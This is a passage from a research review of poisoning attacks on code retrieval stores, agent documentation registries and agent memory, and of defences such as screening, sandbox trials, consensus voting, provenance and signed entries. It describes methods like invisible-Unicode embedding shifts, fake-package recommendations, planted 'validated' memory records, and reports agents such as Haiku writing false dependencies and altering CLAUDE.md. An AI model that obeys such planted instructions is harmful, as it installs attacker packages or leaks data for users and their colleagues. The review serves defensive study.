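*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tested whether such pages could make a model import a package of the attacker's choice. The attacker can add documents to the store and publish packages, but does not know what users will ask. To imitate this, the researchers let the attacker tune the documents on 80% of a set of real programming questions, then tested them on the other 20%.

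For each attack, the researchers took genuine documents about a popular package and inserted a comment recommending the attacker's package instead, usually as a safer or more stable version. They also inserted a short, mostly gibberish string that an automated search had chosen to bring each document's embedding closer to those of the practice questions. They left the rest of each document unchanged, so it still resembled genuine documentation.

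The model received ten documents with each question, and the attack succeeded if the model's code imported the attacker's package. The researchers tried 21 package names, six of which came from real malicious packages. The table shows average success rates, with each package name counted equally.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
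| Python (12 names) | 8% | 33% | 27% | 17% | 14% | 15% |
| Rust (5 names) | 17% | 39% | 41% | 32% | 24% | 68% |
| JavaScript (4 names) | 2% | 8% | 8% | 4% | 10% | 12% |

The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time in only 12 of the 126 combinations of package name and model, and its average success rate was 21%. The abstract highlights rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, which draw charts. For matplotlib, GPT-4o mini imported the attacker's version in 68% of cases, but the other five models did so in 3% to 27%. For seaborn, the researchers tried five false names, and only "malware_seaborn" exceeded 50%, with two of the models. The seaborn rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so they are probably based on 15 questions, in which case a single answer would change a rate by almost seven percentage points.

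In Python and Rust, getting the poisoned documents retrieved was easier than getting the model to follow them. The poisoned matplotlib documents made up 0.15% of the store but filled more than seven of the ten places in an average search. With the same documents, the attack succeeded 3% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo and 68% of the time against GPT-4o mini. The JavaScript attacks were weaker at retrieval, where only about two of the ten documents returned were poisoned.

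Ye and colleagues also report that the attack works when only 0.01% of the store is poisoned. With DeepSeek-V3, the success rate began to rise at that level, which was 3% of the documents mentioning matplotlib. But it reached only 27% with this model when the researchers poisoned every relevant document they had found, so the 0.01% and 50% figures do not refer to the same attack.

Package names that suggested safety or a new version generally worked better than misspellings, which the models tended to correct. A misspelling of "requests", a Python library for web traffic, worked on GPT-4o mini about once in every eight questions and never on the other five models. The attack can also work without the optimized string. With only a plain security recommendation, GPT-4o mini imported the attacker's Python packages in 13% of cases on average, compared with 33% for the full attack.

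Ye and colleagues' main results assume that the attacker tuned the documents on the same embedding model that the victim uses. When they switched the victim to three other embedding models, average success across three Python packages fell from 35% to between 5% and 14%. They also warn that a reranker could weaken the attack. In a demonstration, they got Copilot to suggest a malicious package, but they give no success rate for real coding agents. As of September 2025, they knew of no such attack outside the laboratory.

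### Changes that a reader cannot see

A string of gibberish could make a reviewer suspicious, although Ye and colleagues argue that people expect some junk in code manuals. *RAG-Pull* (Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, 2025) used invisible changes instead. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes characters that most programs do not display. Some embedding models still process them, so adding a few can move a text's vector without changing what a person sees.

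The researchers tested six malicious code snippets, one at a time, in stores of safe Java or Python code. They inserted invisible characters into the stored snippet, the user's request or both, using an automated search to choose the characters and their positions. The search needed only the similarity scores, not access to the inside of the embedding model. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six snippets.

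| What the attacker changed | Snippet in the top five results | Snippet in the model's code, with one result supplied | Snippet in the model's code, with five results supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored snippet only | 0–17% | 0–8% | 0–7% |
| Request only | 2–99.6% | 0–63% | 1–20% |
| Both | 100% | 43–98% | 9–55% |

Only the first row is knowledge-base poisoning in the ordinary sense. To change the request, the attacker must also control something between the user and the search, such as a website that offers to improve prompts. The paper's abstract emphasizes the near-perfect results from changing both the request and the knowledge base. Its text gives the best end-to-end rate as 99.44%, but the highest rate in the detailed results is 98.44%.

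Changing the stored snippet is harder than changing the request because every genuine entry keeps its similarity to the request, and the malicious one has to outrank them. Changing the request makes it less similar to all the genuine entries at once. Even the 17% for stored snippets may overstate how well the attack works, since Stambolic and colleagues acknowledge that one of their more successful snippets already ranked high for many requests.

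The snippets also poorly matched what users wanted. For the Java set and one of the Python sets, the researchers used a short, general-purpose piece of malicious code regardless of the task, and the model often left it out when it had alternatives. With both the request and the Java snippet changed, the snippet appeared in 84% of outputs when it was the only result, but in 9% when the model received five results. The rate fell even though the prompt described the retrieved code as trusted and told the model to merge every snippet.

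In a separate experiment closer to the problem of look-alike entries, Stambolic and colleagues used pairs of Java programs, one safe and one vulnerable, that differed only in small parts. The request was initially closer to the safe version in about 80% of cases. After they added invisible characters equal to 20% of the text's length, it was closer to the vulnerable version in about 80%. An attacker who starts from a near copy of a genuine entry therefore has a much smaller distance to close.

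The safe code may have matched the requests better at first because a language model had written each request from the safe version. The initial match therefore does not necessarily show that embeddings can recognize security.

The attack fails if the system removes invisible characters before embedding the text, though some of these characters have legitimate uses, such as in emoji. It also fails if the embedding model ignores invisible characters. The researchers tested one embedding model and one code-writing model, Codestral 22B from 2024.

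### A poisoned guide fetched by name

Neither study shows what a complete coding agent does with a false guide. A demonstration from March 2026 does, although it skips the search. The demonstration concerns Context Hub, a registry of documentation for coding agents that the AI researcher Andrew Ng had launched that month. Its guides explain how to use application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program use another company's service. According to the launch announcement, quoted by Downes (2026) in *Context Hub*, an agent that finds a gap in the documentation can also save a note about its workaround.

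LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes the test. Mickey Shmueli, who ran it, develops LAP, an open-source competitor that builds its documentation from official specifications and accepts no community contributions. Shmueli therefore had an interest in the outcome, though the report discloses this and gives the results of all 240 runs.

Shmueli wrote two guides, one for connecting bank accounts through Plaid and one for taking payments through Stripe. Each guide included a nonexistent package in its installation steps and example code, and an instruction for the agent to add the package to CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads in later sessions. Claude Code then set up a project from each guide with three models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) at four effort levels, ten times each. The host machine reset the project folder between runs.

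| Outcome, out of 40 runs | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the false dependency into the project: Plaid | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Wrote the false dependency into the project: Stripe | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Warned the user: Plaid | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Warned the user: Stripe | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| Changed the instruction file: Plaid | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Changed the instruction file: Stripe | 36 | 23 | 15 |

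Haiku, the smallest of the three models, wrote the false package into every project and never warned the user. Sonnet did so in 44% of its runs and warned in 48%, and in some runs it did both. Opus kept the package out of the code and the dependency list in all 80 runs, but recorded it in the instruction file in 15 of the Stripe runs. A colleague who downloaded one of those projects would also get the false instruction, and so would their agent.

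Sonnet seems to have done better at higher effort levels. It wrote the false dependency in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower levels and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. Opus warned more often at the higher levels, in 27 of 40 runs compared with 12 of 40 at the lower ones. It also changed the Stripe instruction file more often at the higher levels, in 10 of 20 runs compared with 5 of 20, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

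Opus warned much more often about Plaid than about Stripe. LAP suggests that the fake Stripe package seemed more plausible because Stripe has so many real packages, but the two guides also differed in structure, so the test does not establish the cause.

The setup made the attack easier. Its instructions told the agent to consult Context Hub before writing code and to follow the setup steps, and the user's prompt named the guide. Context Hub served the guide from the local disk, with no vector search and no genuine guide competing, so the results measure how agents treat a false document once they have it, not how often they would find one. But the package was missing from the Python package index, which may have helped the models detect that something was wrong. A real attacker would publish the package before or soon after planting the guide.

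Because the test used a local copy, Shmueli also did not test whether the maintainers would accept a poisoned guide. Anyone can propose a guide through GitHub, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Around the time of the test, the project had merged 58 of its 97 closed contributions. That rate is weak evidence of how maintainers would treat a poisoned guide, since most contributors are presumably honest, but LAP found no automatic check of the content at any stage. It also reports that maintainers merged documentation contributions within hours while three security fixes remained unreviewed. A vulnerability report from 12 March had been assigned to a maintainer but had no public reply, and the weakness was still present when the test ended on 23 March.

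Context7, a similar service, had a related flaw in a feature that let library maintainers add instructions for AI assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Upstash, which runs Context7, learned of the flaw on 18 February 2026 and released a fix five days later. SC Media adds that there was reportedly no evidence of real attacks.

### Real agents and unclaimed names

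Agents also install unknown packages without being told to follow a test document. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, September 2026) describes an Israeli startup's study of files that companies publish to explain their products to AI agents. The researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, a file pointed to a package or domain name that nobody had registered.

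The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that only contacted their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had installed one. A few dozen more installations followed, and records showed that agents including Claude and OpenAI's Codex were involved. The study does not report how many agents read the files and declined to install anything, so the success rate is unknown.

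The companies had written these files in good faith. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and invented documentation as possible causes. Such a mistake becomes an attack when a stranger registers the package's name, without any change to the documentation. A reviewer who approved the page while its package was genuine would have been right to do so.

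At least one incident suggests deliberate planting. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) relays a report from the company Forever Security, which found a file in a customer's downloads folder with instructions for coding agents to install a known malicious package. The company stopped the agent before any code ran and could not determine how the file had arrived. Agents read such files automatically instead of finding them by searching a knowledge base, but the file relied on the same tendency to follow written setup steps.

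### Planted memories of success

Experience records also help an attacker because they present advice as something that has already worked. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records in the memory of DataInterpreter, an agent that writes and runs code to analyze data. DataInterpreter is part of MetaGPT, a framework in which several agents collaborate on software.

When DataInterpreter receives a request q, it retrieves similar past requests along with the steps taken for each. These go into the prompt as demonstrations. If the new task succeeds, the agent saves it too:

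M ← M ∪ {(q, R_q)}

Here M is the memory and R_q is the agent's record of how it handled q. The pair does not show whether the agent did the work or someone else wrote the record.

The attacker in this study cannot edit the memory directly, so they supply a document that looks like ordinary project notes and contains code. The agent runs the code while reading the document, which builds a store of records in a location that later sessions use. The researchers filled the store with 100 sound records and 10 bad ones. The bad ones recommended shortcuts, such as skipping a data check or sending files to an outside server, and labeled these shortcuts validated and safe.

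This route requires an agent that will run code from a document it has been given. An attacker who can get code run this way could often do harm immediately, without using the agent's memory, but planted records can also affect later sessions and other users after the attacker has gone. Srivastava and He also describe MINJA, an earlier attack that gets malicious records into an agent's memory through ordinary requests.

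To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 12 routine requests, on tasks such as cleaning data and preparing reports. They calculated the share of retrieved records that were poisoned:

PRP = Σpᵢ / Σtᵢ

Across all requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, even though poisoned records made up only 9.1% of the store.

DataInterpreter searches twice, once by shared words and once by embeddings, and keeps the top three results from each, so a planted record needs to do well in only one search. This partly explains the result, but the choice of requests probably mattered more. The researchers wrote the bad records to match common tasks, then tested with requests on several of the same subjects, including checking a table's structure and anonymizing data. The 47.9% is therefore an estimate for an attacker who has guessed the subject correctly, and it comes from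 only 12 requests. A store filled by real use might also hold more records on those subjects than the researchers' 100, which would make planted records less likely to rank in the top three.

The experiment measured only retrieval. Srivastava and He state in the abstract and conclusion that the agent went on to adopt the unsafe shortcuts, but they do not report how often this happened or how the agent compared with one whose memory was clean.

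They expect the agent to imitate the records because the prompt presents each one as a worked example from a successful task, and the agent has no way to check where it came from. They call this tendency a "semantic imitation heuristic". The study assumes the tendency exists, which is reasonable given that Claude Sonnet 5 usually followed its own misleading notes in Liang and colleagues' experiment. However, those notes were written in good faith, and an agent might be warier of a record that recommends sending data to a stranger's server than of one about updating a test.

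### Who checks an entry and how long it lasts

The three kinds of store differ in who might catch a bad entry beforehand and what it takes to get rid of it.

| Store | Who might review a new entry | When a bad entry stops being retrieved | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code examples | Maintainers of the original project, or whoever compiles the collection | When the operator removes it or rebuilds the store from a corrected source | Programs that already contain the flaw |
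| Documentation | The library's authors or the registry's maintainers | When they correct the page and saved copies expire | Installed packages and altered project instructions |
| Experience records | Often nobody, because the agent saves them itself | When someone finds and deletes it, or clears the memory | New records of tasks in which the agent followed it |

With public code and documentation, a person has at least one chance to reject a bad entry, even if that person is hurried or looks only for errors in the text. Once a documentation service's maintainers correct a page, every agent that fetches a fresh copy gets the corrected version. A company that has copied the page into its own store has to update that copy separately.

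An experience store has no published original to correct. DataInterpreter saves a record when the task succeeds, and a shortcut that skips a check can make success more likely. A planted record can therefore start the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues describe, in which the agent saves new records containing the same bad step. If the agent later condenses several records into one lesson, the connection to the planted ones may be lost.

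## Reading and testing entries before use

Often nobody reads an agent's experience records before the agent uses them, but software can check them. A model can read each retrieved entry, an analysis tool can scan its code, or the agent can try the advice in a container and undo the result. These checks catch many irrelevant or broken entries but are much less reliable against a poisoned entry that suits the task and works as described.

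### What a reranker can and cannot detect

A reranker can use details that a similarity score obscures. Suppose an agent is setting up a project on Python 3.10 and retrieves a record whose advice requires Python 3.11. A reranker that also receives the project's Python version can drop the record, but only if the record includes that requirement. A reranker can also drop records that don't address the error, such as the grafted ones in SetupX's noisy store that match a Poetry conflict but recommend a compiler.

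Rerankers usually score entries by relevance, and a harmful entry can be highly relevant. Zhou and colleagues gave SetupX's reranker four selection rules, none of them about whether the advice is true or safe. The reranker that Gadey and colleagues used scores how well each candidate matches the request, and all 85 of their planted functions passed it.

In one of their examples, a genuine Java function for downloading log files passes the file name through securityCheck, which keeps the path inside the log folder. The planted version calls filename.trim() instead, which only removes spaces from the ends of the name. Both functions download log files, so both answer the request. The attacker can also add the comment "All file paths are validated and normalized", which might improve the match with a request that mentions security.

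A model instructed to look for security flaws would catch some of these functions, since the agents in Sun and colleagues' study could often find such bugs when reviewing their own code. But a reader can't detect some falsehoods from the text alone. If a record claims that a certain package resolves the Poetry conflict, the reader has to look up the package to learn whether it exists and who publishes it.

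### Screening for malicious entries

*HEAMS* (2026) tested how well a language model can screen an agent's memories specifically for poison. The test used 360 attacks of six types on a memory system called MilaMem. Without screening, 60% of the answers followed the poisoned memory. Screening memories both before storage and after retrieval reduced this to 11.4% (41 of 360).

A system can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses to answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a three-layer defense for an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations. In some settings no attack succeeded, but this was because the defense filtered on provenance and refused to answer, not because it recognized false content.

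Screening is hardest when the agent wrote the bad entry itself. If an agent stores a summary of a poisoned document, the entry will be in the agent's usual style. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that without provenance, nothing distinguishes that entry from a summary of a harmless document.

### CodeGuarder: security advice beside the examples

CodeGuarder, which Lin's group introduced in April 2025 in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, leaves poisoned examples in the prompt and tries to counteract them. It has its own store of security notes, which a language model wrote from known vulnerabilities and their fixes. Each note describes what the vulnerable code was for, why it was unsafe and how developers fixed it, and includes the code before and after the fix.

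CodeGuarder uses a language model to split each coding request into small steps, such as allocating memory and copying a string. It retrieves the two notes most similar to each step, ranks the steps by how often language models produce the flaws in those notes, and keeps the top five. A note about null pointers counts for more than a note about division by zero, because null-pointer errors made up 40% of the flaws in an earlier survey of generated code, compared with 1.5% for division by zero. The notes go into the prompt along with the retrieved examples.

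The researchers tested four models on requests from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark. The table shows the percentage of generated code in which a detector found no flaw, averaged over C, C++, Java and Python. "CG" means that CodeGuarder was on.

| | Clean store | Clean, CG | Attacker knows the requests | Same, CG | Attacker sees only the store | Same, CG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.07 | 74.66 | 50.07 | 67.43 | 58.03 | 75.34 |
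| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.88 | 78.28 | 51.22 | 70.22 | 57.91 | 76.42 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 60.05 | 69.74 | 51.99 | 65.45 | 62.54 | 70.62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 61.37 | 69.65 | 49.01 | 62.97 | 61.71 | 70.43 |
| *Average* | 60.84 | 73.08 | 50.57 | 66.52 | 60.05 | 73.20 |

(The paper gives 73.29 for DeepSeek-Coder in the last column, but its four language scores average 70.43.)

The abstract reports a relative improvement of 31.53% against the attacker who knows the requests, which is a rise of 16 percentage points, from 50.57% to 66.52%. Most of that rise has little to do with poisoning, because CodeGuarder also raised the average by 12 points with a clean store. Poisoning lowered the average by 10.3 points without CodeGuarder and by 6.6 points with it, so CodeGuarder removed only about a third of the damage. The other attack had lowered the average by less than one point without CodeGuarder, so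 it gives little evidence of resistance to poisoning.

The detector matches code against patterns for 50 types of flaw. 96% of its alarms are correct, but it can miss unsafe code. The advice doesn't seem to break programs. When nothing was poisoned, all four models passed about as many tests on two standard programming benchmarks with CodeGuarder as without it, or slightly more.

CodeGuarder's effect varied widely by type of flaw. With DeepSeek-V3, it prevented 89% of memory-buffer errors on average, but only 8% of flaws that let a user reach files outside a folder. It prevented 5% of flaws that let a user put scripts into a web page, though this figure is based on 13 cases, all in JavaScript, which the security notes did not cover.

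### CodePoisonRAG against CodeGuarder

Gadey and colleagues repeated their attack with CodeGuarder switched on. The success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.40 with Qwen 3.5 9B, from 0.80 to 0.60 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from 0.93 to 0.71 with Code Llama. In the Code Llama test, 84 of the 85 planted functions still reached the model, which is expected because CodeGuarder does not remove entries.

Code Llama still wrote code that accessed memory outside a buffer in four of the five cases targeting that error, although CodeGuarder had prevented most such errors in its own evaluation. Qwen's code allowed access outside a folder in only two of ten cases, although CodeGuarder had done poorly on that error before. How well a model follows the advice may therefore matter as much as whether CodeGuarder has the right note.

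The defense may even have had an advantage in this test, because Gadey and colleagues built their planted functions from the dataset behind CodeGuarder's notes. If they used the standard notes, some of those notes probably described the check that the attacker had removed. Lin's group took their planted code and security notes from different datasets, because an overlap would have made the poison easier to counter.

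The exact rates are uncertain, as they were without the defense. A second judge found the target flaw in 61% of Qwen's defended outputs, while the first found it in 40%. No control run tested CodeGuarder with harmless examples, so the poison may not have caused all of Code Llama's 60 vulnerable outputs. The defense raised the average generation time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

### Scanning the code in an entry

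Static analysis, which looks for unsafe patterns in code without running it, could filter out planted examples before a model reads them. Some of CodePoisonRAG's functions look easy to detect this way. In one C function, the attack replaces snprintf, which limits how much text it writes, with sprintf, which does not. A simple rule against sprintf would catch this.

The log-file function is harder to check because the entry holds only that function, and securityCheck is defined elsewhere in the original project. If the tool treats a path as unsafe even after an unknown function has checked it, it flags the genuine version too. If it treats the path as safe, an attacker can keep the name securityCheck and write a version that does nothing.

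Existing tests of these tools give only indirect evidence of how well they would filter a knowledge base. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) used Semgrep, a pattern-matching tool, to look for poisoned Python examples in training data. Semgrep can handle isolated snippets, so it is a plausible choice for a knowledge base too. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) scanned finished code with GitHub's CodeQL, which covered only some of the 25 common weakness types under study.

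A strict filter could also remove a large share of genuine entries. In CodeSearchNet, a widely used collection of open-source code, Lin's group found that 684 of 841 Java examples that used random numbers relied on a weak generator. A weak generator is dangerous for creating passwords but harmless for shuffling a playlist, and the snippet may not show how a future developer will use it.

### Trying the advice in a sandbox

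A trial tests what an entry does instead of what it says. When SetupX tries a record, it goes through five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container and puts it on top of a stack of earlier ones.
2. The agent reads the record's advice and writes commands that suit the project.
3. It runs the commands in order and stops if one reports failure.
4. It compares the errors before and after.
5. It keeps the changes if the trial succeeded and restores the snapshot otherwise.

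The grafted record pairs "version solving failed" with advice to install a compiler. The compiler installs without trouble, so the third step detects no problem. But Poetry still reports the same conflict, and SetupX restores the snapshot. The bad entry has wasted some time, but none of its changes remain in the container.

By contrast, the copy of the genuine Poetry record with a malicious package added would pass the trial, because all its commands succeed and the error disappears. SetupX would then keep the changes, including the malicious package. Even if the trial failed for another reason, restoring the container would not undo the theft of any passwords the package had already sent to the attacker. A sandbox limits this harm only if it contains no secrets or has no network connection, and installing packages usually requires a connection.

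Advice to abandon Poetry and use pip falls in between. Following it may get the agent past the immediate error but install versions that conflict several steps later. Zhou and colleagues anticipated such delayed failures, so the agent can also go back several snapshots at once, but it first has to identify the earlier fix as the cause of the later problem.

How much a trial shows depends on what it counts as success. Zhou and colleagues used their prosecutor and judge to check three other setup tools' own signs of success, such as a command finishing without an error. The tools' reported success rates were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than their pass rates under the prosecutor and judge. SetupX's comparison of errors is a better test than the exit code alone, but the researchers did not run the agent without trials and rollback, so it is unknown how much these contributed to its score.

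Developers can also test a record before an agent saves it. In *MemGuard* (2026), a verifier checks whether each finished run completed the task, whether its evidence is consistent, whether it executed validly and whether its lesson would generalize. Lessons from failed runs can be shown to the agent as warnings rather than as steps to follow. This should help against honest mistakes, although a run that succeeded by luck can pass most of these checks.

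A trial of the planted log-file function would also succeed, for the same reason that functional tests miss its flaw.

### Answering from each entry separately

When a model reads all the retrieved entries together, a single bad one can mislead it. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured this with a small Llama model that checked factual claims. The model was fooled in 0.4% of cases with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

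RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately, or from small groups of passages, and then combines the answers, for instance by counting keywords. A bad passage can therefore affect only the answer it was used for. For some questions, this makes it possible to prove that a limited number of bad passages cannot spoil the result, whatever they contain.

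*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating so many answers. It retrieves K texts and represents every combination of n of them as a vector. It then finds the smallest ball that is centered on one of these vectors and contains more than half of them, and bases the answer on the texts in the central combination.

The guarantee requires that most combinations contain no planted text. If ε of the K retrieved texts are planted, the condition is

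C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

The main experiments used K = 8 and n = 3, which gives 56 combinations. One planted text leaves 35 of them clean, which is more than half, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee tolerates one bad text in eight. With n = 1, the same condition would tolerate three, because five of the eight texts would still be clean.

The method did well in tests on general questions. With Mistral-7B on the Natural Questions dataset, it cut the attack success rate from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%. It took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. *RAGSentinel* (2026), another method based on consensus, reports a similar drop in attack success with a Llama model, from 38% to 3%.

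Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far planted texts can move the combined vector, which is a weaker guarantee than a correct answer. In their attack tests, this limit averaged at least 0.84 radians, or 48 degrees. In Cao's tests, the angle between a sentence and its negation was about 14 to 22 degrees. The comparison is rough because the embedding models differ, but a limit as large as Tan's would not rule out the opposite advice.

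Tan and colleagues write that the guarantee holds even when planted and genuine texts have very similar embeddings. But to prove that the center of the ball stays with the genuine texts, they assume that the two groups are geometrically separable. That assumption is least safe when planted entries are made to resemble genuine ones.

### When imitations are the majority

*RAGShield* (2026) gives the usual bound for a simple vote among k equally weighted sources, which is reliable only if fewer than k/2 are compromised. Suppose a search for the Poetry conflict returns three genuine records and five imitations that recommend pip. The vote favors pip. No rule that only compares the eight records could reliably do better, because they would look the same if the five were genuine and the three were planted.

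The bound applies to the retrieved entries, not to the whole store. A small share of poisoned entries in the store is therefore not reassuring, because planted texts made up most of the retrieved entries in some attacks tested by Zhang and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) shows the effect of adding more planted passages by counting how often, in 100 questions, the system endorsed the attacker's answer. With one planted passage per question, what appears to be keyword aggregation cut the count on Natural Questions from 42 to 20. With five passages, it cut the count only from 59 to 47.

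A single planted entry can also determine the result if the genuine entries retrieved with it are irrelevant. In CodePoisonRAG, the planted function was one of three retrieved examples. If the other two perform different tasks, a model that reads each example separately may reply that it found nothing relevant in them, which leaves the planted function as the only basis for the answer. Retrieving more examples would help only if the store contained other sound functions for the same task.

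*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) instead links every pair of documents that contradict each other, then keeps the largest set of documents with no links between them. It guarantees that the chance of keeping a malicious document becomes very small as more documents are retrieved, provided that the malicious share stays below a limit. However, it would still keep five imitations that agree with one another over three genuine records that contradict them.

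Voting also loses its guarantee if its only role is to select entries for the model to read. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains that a majority can protect the top result, but a poisoned document can still rank second or third and reach the prompt.

A-MemGuard applies a similar idea to agent memory. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the model reasons from each retrieved record separately, and the system filters out records that lead to reasoning different from the consensus. *MAFIA* (2026) tested its consistency checker on agents that work with medical records. The checker flagged 72% to 81% of the poisoned records that the agents retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. A genuine record may differ from the others because it describes an unusual case.

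The check also needs enough records to compare. When the agent has only one, there is no consensus, and the version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. But more records don't always help. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the memory with consistent forged records until they become the consensus.

Code is harder to combine than short answers. Two correct functions for the same task may share few lines, so counting shared words would not produce a working program. An agent could instead vote on narrower decisions. For the Poetry conflict, it could use each record separately to decide whether to stay with Poetry or switch to pip, then count the results before writing any commands.

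## Provenance: recording where an entry came from

Provenance is the record of who or what produced an entry, from which source, and how it has been changed since. It might help when five imitations outweigh three genuine entries about a Poetry conflict. If one account wrote all five imitations within an hour, an operator could count them as one source instead of five.

Provenance can show that an entry's text has not changed since it was stored. It can also show who or what produced the entry, such as a library's maintainers, a colleague or a particular run of the agent. This helps an operator decide whether to trust the source, but that decision also depends on the source's competence, security and motives.

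Provenance doesn't establish that an entry is true. A library's maintainers can publish a wrong version number on a page that is unaltered, correctly attributed and from a source that usually deserves trust, while an anonymous comment can contain the right fix.

### What to record

Zhou and colleagues gave SetupX's experience records no field for their origin or for the judge's verdict behind them. A more useful record for a coding agent would include these fields:

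| Field | Example for the Poetry record | What an operator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository and commit (the exact version of its files) | The project that the agent was installing | Check whether the project has changed since |
| Run | The log of the installation | Repeat the run to see whether the fix really caused the success |
| Author | The account and the model that wrote the record | Find other entries from a compromised account or an unreliable model |
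| Later edits | Each merge or rewrite, with its date and editor | Restore an earlier version |
| Verdict | The prosecutor's charges and the judge's ruling | Review the record if the judge turns out to make a certain kind of mistake |

These fields would help with honest mistakes as well as attacks. A commit could show that advice about React 18 predates a project's move to React 19. A link to the run would let someone test a lesson that came from a lucky success.

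The software that stores an entry should fill in these fields from what it observes, because an attacker who writes the entry can also write a false label. For example, the planted records in MemoryGraft described their unsafe shortcuts as validated. Even an honest writer may cite a run that doesn't support the lesson. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) therefore checks memories against the history of the agent's interactions, including evidence that the writer did not attach.

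### One label or several

Each grafted entry in SetupX's noisy store combines parts of three genuine records, so a single provenance label can be wrong or incomplete. Suppose an entry's signals come from a run with a Poetry conflict and its advice comes from a run with a missing compiler. A label that names only the Poetry run gives the right source for the signals but the wrong one for the advice. A label that lists all three runs is accurate but doesn't show which part came from which run.

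Separate labels expose the mismatch. The run numbers here are invented.

| Part of the entry | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Python 3.9 on Linux | Run 112 |
| Signals | "version solving failed" | Run 208 |
| Advice | Install a compiler | Run 341 |

Software can now check whether any single run fixed this error with this advice. None did, so the software can hold the entry back. Rejecting every entry that draws on several runs would be too strict, because SetupX also combines signals and advice when it merges duplicates. In a proper merge, each contributing run had both the error and a fix for it.

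Separate labels would also help if someone copied the Poetry record and added a malicious package, because the advice would have a different author from the rest. They would not help if an attacker prepared a repository that led the agent to write a bad record itself, because every part of that record would come from the same real run.

### Signed entries

Labels are of little use if an attacker can rewrite them. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, protects an agent's memory with a cryptographic tag. When the agent saves an entry, a separate server computes

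tag = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ID ‖ timestamp)

HMAC is a standard function that mixes data with a secret key K, and ‖ means that the pieces are joined. An attacker without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid tag, and changing the text, session or time makes the old tag invalid. The search ignores entries without a valid tag.

Sharma tested this on 15 questions about an invented company's policies. When the attacker wrote false entries directly into the database, the attack succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases without a defense and in none with the tags, because untagged entries never reach the model. When a legitimate user planted the false entry through the agent, the server tagged it like any other, and the attack still succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases.

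An attacker can also deceive the agent when it is the trusted writer. In another test, an attacker's ordinary requests led the agent to write and tag the false entries itself. These entries appeared in the search results in all 150 trials, and without further protection, 65% of the answers repeated the false claim.

For such cases SMSR adds a vote. It retrieves 20 entries, answers the question five times from five entries drawn at random, and has a judge model label each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The most common label wins. If one of the 20 entries is false, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is

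Σ C(5, i) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75⁵⁻ⁱ for i = 3 to 5, or about 10.4%

The attack succeeded in 8.0% of trials under these conditions, and in 5.3% when the agent had written the false entry itself. With three false entries among 13, it succeeded in about 93%. The vote also requires ten model calls per question instead of one, and a judge that can recognize a malicious answer. A judge may be unable to determine whether unfamiliar advice about Poetry is sound.

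Sharma presents a proof that no filter can guarantee protection by checking content alone. As stated, the result is too strong, because a filter that rejected every entry would stop the attack. The argument holds for a filter that admits any fluent, relevant text, since an attacker can write fluent, relevant, false entries.

### Signed vectors

Sharma's tag covers an entry's text but not its vector, so an attacker with access to the database could replace the vector and make the entry appear in searches where it doesn't belong. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes a protection against this called VectorPin, although most of the paper is about hiding stolen data inside vectors.

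VectorPin stores a hash of the source text and another of the vector, each a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. It also stores the embedding model's name and the time, then signs all of this with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one, whereas HMAC uses the same key to create and check a tag.

The check gives different results for a bad signature, an altered vector, changed source text and the wrong embedding model. An operator can quarantine an entry whose vector has changed, while changed source text may only mean that someone updated the page. Wanger surveyed seven vector stores, including Chroma, Pinecone and pgvector, and found that none had a built-in check of this kind.

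Wanger acknowledges that the signature has limits. Someone who steals the private key can sign anything. If an attacker alters a page before the system embeds it, the system signs the altered page and the later check passes. A signature copied to a different collection can also pass the check unless the signed data identifies both the record and its collection. A signature also doesn't show that advice is current, because the signature remains valid after the library changes.

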